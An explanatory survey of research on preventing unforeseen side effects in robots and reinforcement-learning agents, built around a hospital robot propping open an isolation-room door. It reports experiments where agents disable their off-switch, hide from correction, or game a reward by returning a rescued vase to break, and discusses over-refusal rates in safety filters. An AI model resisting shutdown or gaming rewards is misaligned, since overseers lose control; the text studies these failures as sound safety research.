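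Serious accidents often have this pattern, because one collision can lead to others. Li and colleagues therefore add a margin that pushes the learned cost of every unsafe run well above zero. In tests on six simulated robot tasks, the model with this margin and their other additions kept the average true cost under the limit in all six, while the standard model exceeded it in five. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, their model's cost was 18.5 and the standard model's was 27.0. A third method was far too cautious, keeping the cost down to 8.2 but earning only about a quarter as much reward.

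The new method assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. In the hospital, a robotics engineer watching a recording of the propped door would probably mark the run as safe, while an infection-control nurse would mark it as unsafe. Reviewers must recognize the harm in the recording, even though they don't need to think of it in advance.

### Asking which features may change

A robot can also ask about a possible side effect before causing it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe the world as a set of features, such as the position of each box and whether each door is open. If the robot isn't sure it may change a feature, it treats that feature as off limits until a person gives permission.

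Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the algorithm first identifies the relevant ones automatically. A feature is relevant if the robot's best plan would change it under at least one combination of permissions.

The robot may still have more relevant features than a person has time to discuss. Suppose it can ask one question about at most $k$ features. Let $Q$ be the features it asks about and $F$ the ones the person would in fact allow it to change. After the answer, the robot can change only the features in both sets, and $u(Q, F)$ is the value of its best plan under that restriction. The maximum regret of a question is

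$$MR(Q) = \max_{Q',\,F} \big[u(Q', F) - u(Q, F)\big],$$

where $Q'$ is any other question of the same size. This is the most the robot could lose by having asked the wrong question, and the algorithm picks the question for which it is smallest.

For example, the hospital robot makes 80 deliveries per shift if it changes nothing without permission. It would make 96 if it propped the isolation door open, and 100 if it also moved a trolley that blocks the way. Moving the trolley alone wouldn't help. Driving over freshly mopped floors would allow 90 deliveries but save no further time once the door was open. The robot may ask about two of these three features.

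| The robot asks about | What the person would allow in the worst case | Deliveries after the best question | Deliveries after this question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door and trolley | Only the floors | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Door and floors | Door and trolley | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Trolley and floors | Door and trolley | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The fastest plan involves propping the door open and moving the trolley, but the best question asks about the door and the floors. If the person refuses to let the robot prop the door open, permission to cross the floors still helps, but permission to move the trolley is no use.

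Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated office with ten carpets that the robot might not be allowed to dirty. Over 1,500 random layouts, the algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. The number of plans to compute can still double with each additional relevant feature. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions needed to either find a safe policy or prove that there isn't one.

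In the hospital example, this method could prevent the harm before it first happened. Leaving the door open saves time, so the robot would ask permission to do it even if the engineers had never thought of infections. But the person who answers has to understand what the door does. A logistics manager might grant permission that a nurse would refuse.

The wording of the permission also matters. Zhang and colleagues discuss "revertible" doors, which the robot may leave open as long as they are back in their original position when the task ends. If the task lasted a whole shift, the robot could prop the isolation door open for almost eight hours and close it just before the end, which would not bring back the air that had escaped.

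The algorithm also assumes that the robot has a complete model of how its actions affect the features. The robot can ask about the door because the door is a feature in the model. If the extraction grille isn't in the model, the robot will never ask for permission to block it.

### Learning from complaints

A robot can learn about unforeseen side effects from people's reactions. In the method that Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed in 2022, the robot collects feedback, trains a model to predict a penalty for each action in each state, and then plans again. The task keeps priority because the robot may give up only a fixed amount of expected reward, called the slack, to reduce the penalties.

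They compare the best plans with and without the harmful actions to find the smallest slack that would avoid the side effect entirely. For the isolation door, that slack is 96 minus 80, or 16 deliveries per shift. If the hospital were willing to lose only eight deliveries, the robot could close the door each time for four hours of the shift and prop it open for the other four.

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several types of feedback in simulations of a robot pushing a box past rugs and a car driving through puddles. Corrections, where a person stops the robot and names a better action, required the least feedback, but the person had to supervise constantly. The robot also improved a lot after people approved or rejected about 500 randomly chosen actions. When they rejected only actions that caused severe damage, it didn't learn to avoid mild damage. Demonstrations were less reliable,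 even in large numbers, because they contained no information about states the demonstrator never visited.

The method is only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since the robot may cause them before it learns to stop. It also requires the harm to follow immediately from the action. Tuberculosis fails both conditions because it is too serious and appears too late. However, a nurse who finds the door propped open can object at once, and the robot can learn from that objection without anyone falling ill. The robot therefore depends on someone noticing an early sign of the harm, and the room would not be contained until they did.

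The robot also has to record whatever distinguishes harmful cases from harmless ones. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor surface from the robot's data, it had more trouble avoiding the rugs. If a hospital robot didn't record the type of room, the nurses' feedback would look inconsistent in its data. If propping open an isolation room's door deserved a penalty of 10 and propping open nine other doors, such as a linen cupboard's, deserved none, a model trained equally on all ten without the room type would predict a penalty of about 1 for every door.

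Where feedback isn't enough, they suggest changing the environment, for example by moving a rug out of the robot's path. A hospital could similarly install a door that the robot can't hold open.

### Rules from general knowledge

The rule "cause no harm" needs a program that recognizes every harm. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can do this imperfectly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses these models to write rules for robots and to check whether instructions break those rules.

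Given ordinary images of homes and offices, a vision-language model suggested adding something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator edited the picture. The vision-language model then described situations in which a robot might encounter the scene, along with good and bad instructions and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. The model generated these rules from its general knowledge, so no accident had to happen first.

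The researchers combined such rules into "constitutions", lists of principles in plain language. They also had a language model invent cases where a rule would give the wrong result and then rewrite the rule. For example, a strict ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. These revisions raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%.

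The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than the human-written constitutions and the model without a constitution. Its rules came entirely from edited images, but they also improved results on scenarios based on reports of real injuries, which suggests that they apply beyond the scenes used to generate them.

Even the best constitution was wrong about 16% of the time. This figure counts both harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it rejected, so it doesn't show the rate of over-refusal alone. That rate matters because if a filter wrongly rejected 5% of harmless actions, a robot that took 1,000 actions per shift would stop needlessly about 50 times.

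Sermanet and colleagues propose an independent "safety brain" that would check each instruction before it reached the robot's body, but they did not build it. It would resemble a shield, but a shield's guarantee depends on correctly labelled states, and a vision-language model sometimes mislabels them. Sermanet and colleagues warn against using their constitutions where people need safety guarantees. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a later Google DeepMind system that combines this type of reasoning with separate low-level safeguards such as collision avoidance.

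### From knowing a danger to preventing it

Recognizing a danger in a written description is easier than acting safely around it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) tested this difference with ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the DeepMind benchmark. Given a short text based on a real injury report, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. On questions about how a particular action would affect the risk, the top score was only 74%. Performance also fell when the models had to recognize dangers in video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

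Another test measured whether models could apply explicit limits. For example, a model was told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the answers broke the stated limit. The constraint was already on the list, but the model had to judge from an image which objects the constraint applied to.

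These results are for models from September 2025, and newer ones may do better. Jindal and colleagues also found that more time to reason and further training on physical constraints each reduced the errors. According to *ARC* (2026), Google DeepMind added a test called ASIMOV-Agentic with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* argues that such tests still can't establish what a specific robot should be allowed to do at a specific site.

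### Does general knowledge make the propped door foreseeable?

Public guidelines, including those from the CDC and the Curry TB Center, describe the dangers of an open isolation-room door. A model trained on such documents could connect the open door with an infection in the corridor, so engineers with access to that model could no longer reasonably call the harm unforeseeable.

The engineers would still have to ask the language model the right question. "Deliver this parcel to room 12" sounds harmless. If asked whether the robot may prop open the door of an airborne-infection room, the model would probably answer correctly, but anyone who thought to ask that would already suspect a problem. The engineers could solve this by combining two of the methods. The search for relevant features would reveal that the robot's fastest plan leaves the door open, and the language model could then explain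 what might go wrong.

The model would also need to know which room was behind the door. A hospital might convert an ordinary room for a tuberculosis patient overnight, and if nobody put up a sign, the robot's camera would show an ordinary door. Even a correct rule about the door wouldn't help if the extraction fan had failed, because air could leak out of the room even with the door closed. The robot would need a pressure gauge or a connection to the building's ventilation system to detect the failure.

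Harms that nobody has documented are even harder to cover. A new type of wheel might shed particles that interfere with a laboratory test. A model could suggest this possibility from what it has learned about wheels and laboratories, but it could also suggest thousands of others that were equally plausible and mostly harmless. Engineers couldn't turn all of them into constraints without stopping the robot from working, and they would have little evidence for choosing among them.

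## Does penalizing impact remove the need for a list?

Engineers can penalize a robot for changing the world in general, instead of choosing which harms to forbid. The penalty isn't specific to vases, doors or infections, so it might discourage a harm nobody has thought of. Limiting change is appealing because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show, every gain in the reward is a real gain if everything the reward leaves out stays fixed. But a robot can't work without changing something, so engineers still have to decide how to measure change and how much of it to accept.

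### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of an impact penalty into two choices, a baseline and a measure of deviation. Engineers also have to choose a weight for the penalty. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action. The baseline $s'_{t+1}$ is the state the engineers compare it with, the deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference, and the weight $\beta$ sets how much each unit of difference costs.

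Impact penalties commonly use one of three baselines. Suppose the hospital robot moves a trolley at 9:00, a nurse makes a bed at 9:05, and the robot picks up a parcel at 9:10. A starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot started, so all three changes count. An inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since it started, so only the trolley and the parcel count. A stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had skipped only its latest action, so only the parcel counts.

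A penalty is more flexible than a constraint because a large enough reward can outweigh it. A rule against irreversible changes would stop a robot from breaking eggs for an omelette, however much its owner wanted one. With a suitably weighted penalty, the robot would break the eggs but wouldn't break a vase to save a few seconds.

### Three measures of impact

A simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred more.

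Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, considers every state the agent might want to reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get there. With a discount factor $\gamma_r$ below 1, reachability is close to 1 for nearby states and 0 for states the agent can never reach. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set of states $S$:

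$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

For example, a room with three vases has eight possible states if each vase is either whole or broken. Without discounting, all eight are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three leaves one, for a penalty of 0.875. Each further broken vase increases the penalty, but by half as much as the one before.

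Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of a set of states. Each goal has its own reward function, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most future reward the agent could expect under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

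The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The auxiliary goals don't have to include the correct one. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, so Turner and colleagues expect an agent that stays able to pursue many goals to stay able to pursue the correct one too.

AUP also penalizes gains in ability because an agent can gain ability by avoiding being switched off. If AUP penalized only losses, the agent could hide from the engineers who want to correct it and incur no penalty.

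The third measure gives the agent a bonus instead of a penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward it for remaining able to carry out a task that someone may assign later. When each action has a certain outcome, the bonus at time $T$ is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T, s'_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \gamma^{\max(n_i,\, n'_i)}.$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $n_i$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the current state, and $n'_i$ is the number needed from the baseline state. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

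A simpler version uses $\gamma^{n_i}$ and ignores the baseline. It gives the agent an incentive to keep every possible task available, even if that means taking food away from a person who is about to eat it. Using $\max(n_i, n'_i)$ removes this incentive because the maximum is never smaller than $n'_i$, so interfering can't earn the agent a larger bonus than doing nothing would. In a deterministic environment, the bonus with the maximum creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

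Relative reachability protects access to states, AUP protects the agent's current level of ability, and the future-task bonus protects tasks that would have been possible anyway. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the second and third methods protect the agent's own options. These may differ from other people's. A robot that has parked in front of a visitor's wheelchair can drive away at any time, so its options have hardly changed, although the visitor is stuck.

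### Deriving a penalty from an unknown objective

Early impact penalties rested largely on intuition. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, look for a problem to which such a penalty would be the solution. In their model, the agent doesn't know its true objective but has a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the possibilities. After $t$ steps, a person reveals the true objective, and the agent pursues it from then on. Before that, the best policy is the one that maximizes

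$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t, \gamma)\big].$$

The first term is the reward the agent can expect while it waits, where $\bar{R}$ is the average of all the candidate reward functions. The second term measures how well, on average, the agent could then pursue whichever objective the person reveals.

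If the person has the same chance $p$ of revealing the objective at every step, the agent can solve the problem by maximizing a reward that resembles an impact penalty:

$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[V_R(s_i^{\varnothing})\big] - V_R(s_i)\Big].$$

$V_R(s)$ is the best value the agent could obtain from state $s$ under objective $R$, and $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state that would have followed from doing nothing since the start. The formula has the same parts as an impact penalty: an inaction baseline, a deviation equal to the average loss of attainable value, and a weight of $p/(1-p)$. If people take two steps on average to reveal the objective, $p$ is 0.5 and the weight is 1. If they take ten, $p$ is 0.1 and the weight falls to about 0.11, so the agent has less reason to keep its options open when the expected wait is longer.

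For example, suppose the hospital robot gains 2 points by propping the isolation door open for an hour, after which the staff reveal whether containment matters. If the robot assigns a 10% probability that containment matters, in which case a breach would reduce future value by 50 points, the expected loss is 5 points, so it should close the door. But if none of its candidate objectives depends on air pressure, the expected loss is zero and it should prop the door open. The robot doesn't need to know the true objective, but its distribution must include an objective that the harm would make harder to achieve.

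Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this distribution is hard to specify. They think existing penalties are fairly insensitive to it, although they haven't derived any of them as a solution to their problem. AUP, for instance, takes the absolute value of each change, whereas in the derived formula gains under one objective can offset losses under another. Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent can't affect when the correction comes. Without this assumption, an agent that values its own power could have a reason to prevent it from being corrected.

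To test the idea, Turner and colleagues ran an AUP agent and an ordinary one in two small simulated worlds, revealed a new objective after ten steps, and calculated how well each agent could do from there. In the first world, where an agent can push a crate irretrievably into a corner, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In the second, where an agent can bump into a pacing person, it scored higher on 49%, and they couldn't explain the difference. When the new objective penalized the side effect, the AUP agent led by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds. When they reversed that objective, it fell behind by only 2 and 20 points.

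### The hospital door and the weight

The following figures show how an impact penalty could lead the hospital robot to close the door without a rule about doors or infections.

| What the robot does for an hour | Reward | Impact if its model includes air pressure | Impact if its model does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Props the door open | 12 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Closes the door each time | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
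| Stays idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $w$ be the weight on impact. If the model includes air pressure, propping the door scores $12 - 3w$ and closing it scores $10 - 0.5w$. Closing is better than propping when $w$ is above 0.8 and better than idling when $w$ is below 20, so the engineers can get the behaviour they want without setting the weight precisely.

If the model doesn't represent air pressure, both ways of delivering have an impact of 0.5, so propping the door open scores 2 points more than closing it at every penalty weight. No weight makes the robot close the door. It props the door open at weights below 24 and stops delivering at weights above 24.

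In an intermediate case, the model registers the pressure only slightly, and propping the door has an impact of 0.61. Closing the door then wins only for weights between about 18.2 and 20. An engineer who starts at 24 and lowers the weight in steps of 8 would see an idle robot at 24 and a propped door at 16. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that tuning can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour in this way. If propping the door has an impact of 0.6 or less, closing it never wins, because closing causes at least as much measured impact per delivery as propping.

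Even recording the door's position might not be enough. An open door is easy to close, so relative reachability assigns it almost no penalty. If closing it takes one step and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, an open door reduces the reachability of any closed-door state by about 1%. A large penalty would have to come from something the robot can't reverse, such as the escape of infectious air, and the model would have to include that.

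Adding more detail to the model can make the impact measure too sensitive. A moving robot stirs the air throughout the ward, so a model that tracked every air current would measure a huge impact from any delivery. Lindner and colleagues note that in such sensitive environments, a strong penalty prevents the agent from acting at all, while a weak one allows real harms. Coarser features reduce the sensitivity, but engineers might leave out air pressure when they choose them.

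The engineers therefore need some foresight to choose the baseline, what the robot's model represents, and the auxiliary goals, since a goal that never depends on air pressure can't be affected by losing it. But they need to know less than they would to write a list. If they connected the robot to the building's ventilation readings for some other reason, such as avoiding rooms under repair, a broad enough penalty could protect containment even if nobody had thought about infections.

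### Experiments in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds like the cleaning robot's, some of which came from the AI Safety Gridworlds test suite. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used four, each of which tests for a particular fault. In the first, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent should leave the dish alone. In the second, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the third, the agent has to push a box aside without trapping the box in a corner. In the fourth, the agent can disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal.

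Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds. In the first world, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt, because the person eating it would have changed the world from its starting state. With the inaction baseline, most agents in the second world saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have done without them. The stepwise baseline avoided both faults. In the third world, both measures kept the box out of the corner, while the simple measure of getting back to the baseline failed every time. In the fourth, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the inaction baseline disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it also counted gains. The paper gives no results for the stepwise baseline in that world.

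One detail of the design favours the penalties. The researchers tried eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best result on a score that was hidden from the agent and included the side effect. Engineers couldn't choose a weight this way for a harm they hadn't foreseen.

Turner and colleagues (2019) tested AUP in five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. They compared full AUP, which uses the stepwise baseline and predicts several steps ahead, with versions that each differed from it in one design choice.

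| Agent | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP that penalizes only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
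| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The relative reachability agent used an inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices, so the table mostly compares those choices rather than the basic ideas behind the two methods.

They also found that five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate world. If goals were unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "don't cause side effects". But when they set the penalty weight $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent lost all its auxiliary value, and its net reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$. *RLVP* (2026) reports a related failure with a penalty on checkable rule violations rather than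 on impact. When training used the penalty without a task reward, success fell to zero with every random seed.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight of the future-task bonus without looking at side effects. They used the highest weight at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it when a neural network estimated the bonus. In a puzzle with two coins to collect and two boxes in the way, agents with no bonus trapped both boxes. Agents that earned a bonus for being able to return to the start did the same, since collecting a coin already made returning impossible. Agents with an exactly calculated future-task bonus trapped neither box. In a version with three coins and three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and agents using the neural network's estimate trapped 1.04 boxes on average.

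This rule for choosing the weight works well when the agent can avoid the side effect without losing much reward. In the hospital example, closing the door reduces the reward from 12 to 10, or 83% of the maximum. If the rule required 90%, the weight would be below 0.8, and the robot would prop the door open.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Each gridworld had one side effect, which the researchers had planned. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked areas or removing red ones. Green patterns earn nothing and are fragile, so a careless agent easily destroys them.

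Wainwright and Eckersley measure the damage by comparing the green cells after an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. Because some levels change at random, they sample 1,000 later states in each case and calculate how far the cells would have to move to turn one average pattern into the other. They use 100 fixed test levels of each type. They point out that engineers could easily prevent this damage by penalizing it, so the test is meaningful only if the training penalty doesn't single out green cells.

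Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train a neural network that compresses each view of the world into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue this arbitrary goal, then trained on the real task with a penalty for changing that ability.

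| SafeLife task | Side effects compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward compared with that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns near a few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns near many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, even one arbitrary goal helped. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes most goals harder for an agent to pursue, so measuring its ability to pursue almost any one of them would detect some of the damage. But the details of the goal mattered. When they replaced the trained network with a random formula, side effects fell by about half in the fourth task and only slightly, if at all, in the others.

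The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half the side effects of the ordinary agent, rather than 28%. The main comparison tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. At a high enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving.

With a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP in two of the three tasks without random changes. In the fourth task, where cells changed without the agent's involvement, it usually earned no reward.

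SafeLife shows that a penalty can reduce a harm that isn't specified in it. But the agent could always observe the green cells, so the experiment resembles a hospital where the robot already receives pressure readings. It doesn't test what happens when the harm affects something the agent can't observe.

Newer methods keep parts of this design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but counts only negative changes, averaged over several value functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be small AI models or simple checks that score each proposed action. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action, and the method adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs. Weaker overseers restrained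 a deliberately misaligned coding agent, and in text-based games the method reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. In a hospital, an overseer that scored infection risk could detect the open door, but somebody would have to include such an overseer. All of these experiments ran in software, where the computer can record the state of the world far more completely than a robot's sensors can.

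### Other people and chance events

Critics object that an agent that tries to limit change might interfere with other people. The usual reply is to use the inaction baseline, and the proof for the future-task bonus supports this when nothing happens by chance. Chance makes it harder to know what would have happened without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person in those cases or break the vase itself in the other 90%, so it needs to know what the person would have done this time. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside simulation.

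Other people can also weaken the protection. If the robot's model predicts that cleaners will wedge the isolation door open at noon, the baseline includes lost containment from noon on. The robot can then prop the door open without a penalty, even on a day when the cleaners don't come.

In an essay for the research programme AI Safety Camp, Schimpf and Fluri describe an extreme case for the future-task bonus, in which a second, hostile AI would destroy most of what people value if the first agent did nothing. Even if the first agent prevents this, its baseline still contains the destruction. Almost no future task is possible in that baseline, so the bonus falls to zero and the agent maximizes its original, flawed reward. Schimpf and Fluri didn't test this argument.

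### When undoing an effect is good

The stepwise baseline keeps an agent from putting the rescued vase back on the belt, but it can also remove the incentive to prevent damage from the agent's own earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if it then did nothing. After that, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

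The hospital door has the same problem. Suppose it stays open until somebody shuts it, and the robot receives a penalty of 3 each time it opens the door. If the robot closes the door after each of ten deliveries, its penalty is 30 an hour. If it opens the door once and leaves it open, its penalty is 3. The scores are $10 - 30w$ and $12 - 3w$, so leaving the door open scores higher at every weight. The penalty of 0.5 for closing the door requires a baseline that runs from the start of the shift, in which the door would have stayed closed. If the door closes by itself, the robot is instead penalized for holding it open, because the door would shut if the robot did nothing.

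Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the baseline that runs from the start. To stop the agent from undoing its task, they would reward it in every state where the task remains complete, such as when a vase is still intact. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. The continuing reward may outweigh side effects that come with those states, many tasks have no clear point of completion, and the agent gains a reason to avoid being switched off.

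### Harm that appears later

An agent that looks only one step ahead can greatly underestimate a delayed effect. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose its auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch in the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and being switched off is about 250.

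Impact penalties can account for delayed effects by predicting further ahead. For each action, a model simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing afterwards, and the penalty compares these simulated futures. Full AUP passed the off-switch test because it simulated these futures with a perfect model, looking up to nine steps ahead. On a hospital ward, small errors would build up with each step predicted. Schimpf and Fluri argue that such errors make these predictions impossible to compute properly in the real world.

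Assuming the agent does nothing afterwards can also be misleading. Lindner and colleagues point out that a jumping robot would seem certain to land badly, because it can't prepare for the landing in the simulation. They suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

No delivery robot could predict far enough ahead to foresee a harm as slow as tuberculosis, so the model would need to include an early sign such as escaping air.

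### When doing nothing is dangerous

For a car on a winding road, doing nothing soon leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed in 2018 that an agent with a stepwise baseline would then be penalized for almost nothing, since spilling coffee in the car makes little difference if the car is about to crash anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley worry about the opposite error, in which the agent concludes that the least disruptive choice is to stop steering.

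In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues replied that a baseline doesn't need to be safe, because its role is to show what would happen by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for outcomes it didn't cause. This is reasonable for a robot that hasn't started work, but less convincing for a system already in control, because people rely on it to keep acting. If the hospital robot stops in the doorway of the isolation room, it holds the door open, so the baseline already includes the harm the penalty should prevent.

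Engineers could define a safer default, such as following the road or leaving the doorway before stopping. Lindner and colleagues note that this takes expert knowledge and time and isn't always feasible. The default also has to reflect which situations are dangerous, so its designer must foresee some of the same hazards as someone writing a list of constraints.

### Good and bad changes

Most of these measures count how much changes, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Suppose two processes have the same output, but one releases 1 kilogram of a toxic gas and the other releases 3 kilograms of oxygen. Unless the penalty's weight is so high that the controller doesn't run the plant at all, any positive weight will make it choose the toxic process.

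The same problem can discourage helpful actions. If a visitor leaves the isolation door open, AUP could penalize the robot for closing it, even though that would restore the room's containment. Penalizing only losses would avoid this, but agents using the versions of AUP and relative reachability that did so also disabled the off-switch.

The penalty could also give more weight to the states or goals that people value. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning these weights from human feedback. With good weights, the penalty could distinguish toxic gas from oxygen. But Lindner and colleagues point out that designers would then have to specify values for the whole range of possible side effects, which is the difficulty that led designers to use an impact penalty. They suggest that a high impact score could instead prompt the system to ask its designer for feedback, especially when the task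 reward and the penalty conflict.

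## What happens when the system stops, asks or stays close to familiar behaviour?

Asking the designer before taking a high-impact action is a conservative default. Such defaults seem well suited to preventing unforeseen harm, because a system that avoids unfamiliar situations doesn't have to predict what could go wrong in them. But it has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and it needs something safe to do instead.

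### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, a designer expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that doesn't mention lava. A reward that heavily penalized lava would have led to the same behaviour in her lava-free tests, so the robot should consider both rewards equally likely to be the one she meant.

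They write each reward as a weighted sum of features. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights she truly wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the environment she had in mind. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\big]\Big),$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory the robot would follow in $\tilde{M}$ under the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts its features. A designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in her own tests, and $\beta$ sets how good she is at this. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

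Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose the hospital robot thinks an hour with the isolation door open is equally likely to be worth −50 or +50 points. These average zero, so if it maximizes expected reward, it still props the door open for 12 points instead of closing it for 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sample several possible weights and have the robot plan for the worst of them. Propping the door open then scores 12 − 50 = −38, so the robot closes it.

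*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several variants of this planning step, such as taking the worst case for each state or for the whole trajectory. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking a separate worst case for each step of the trajectory was more robust.

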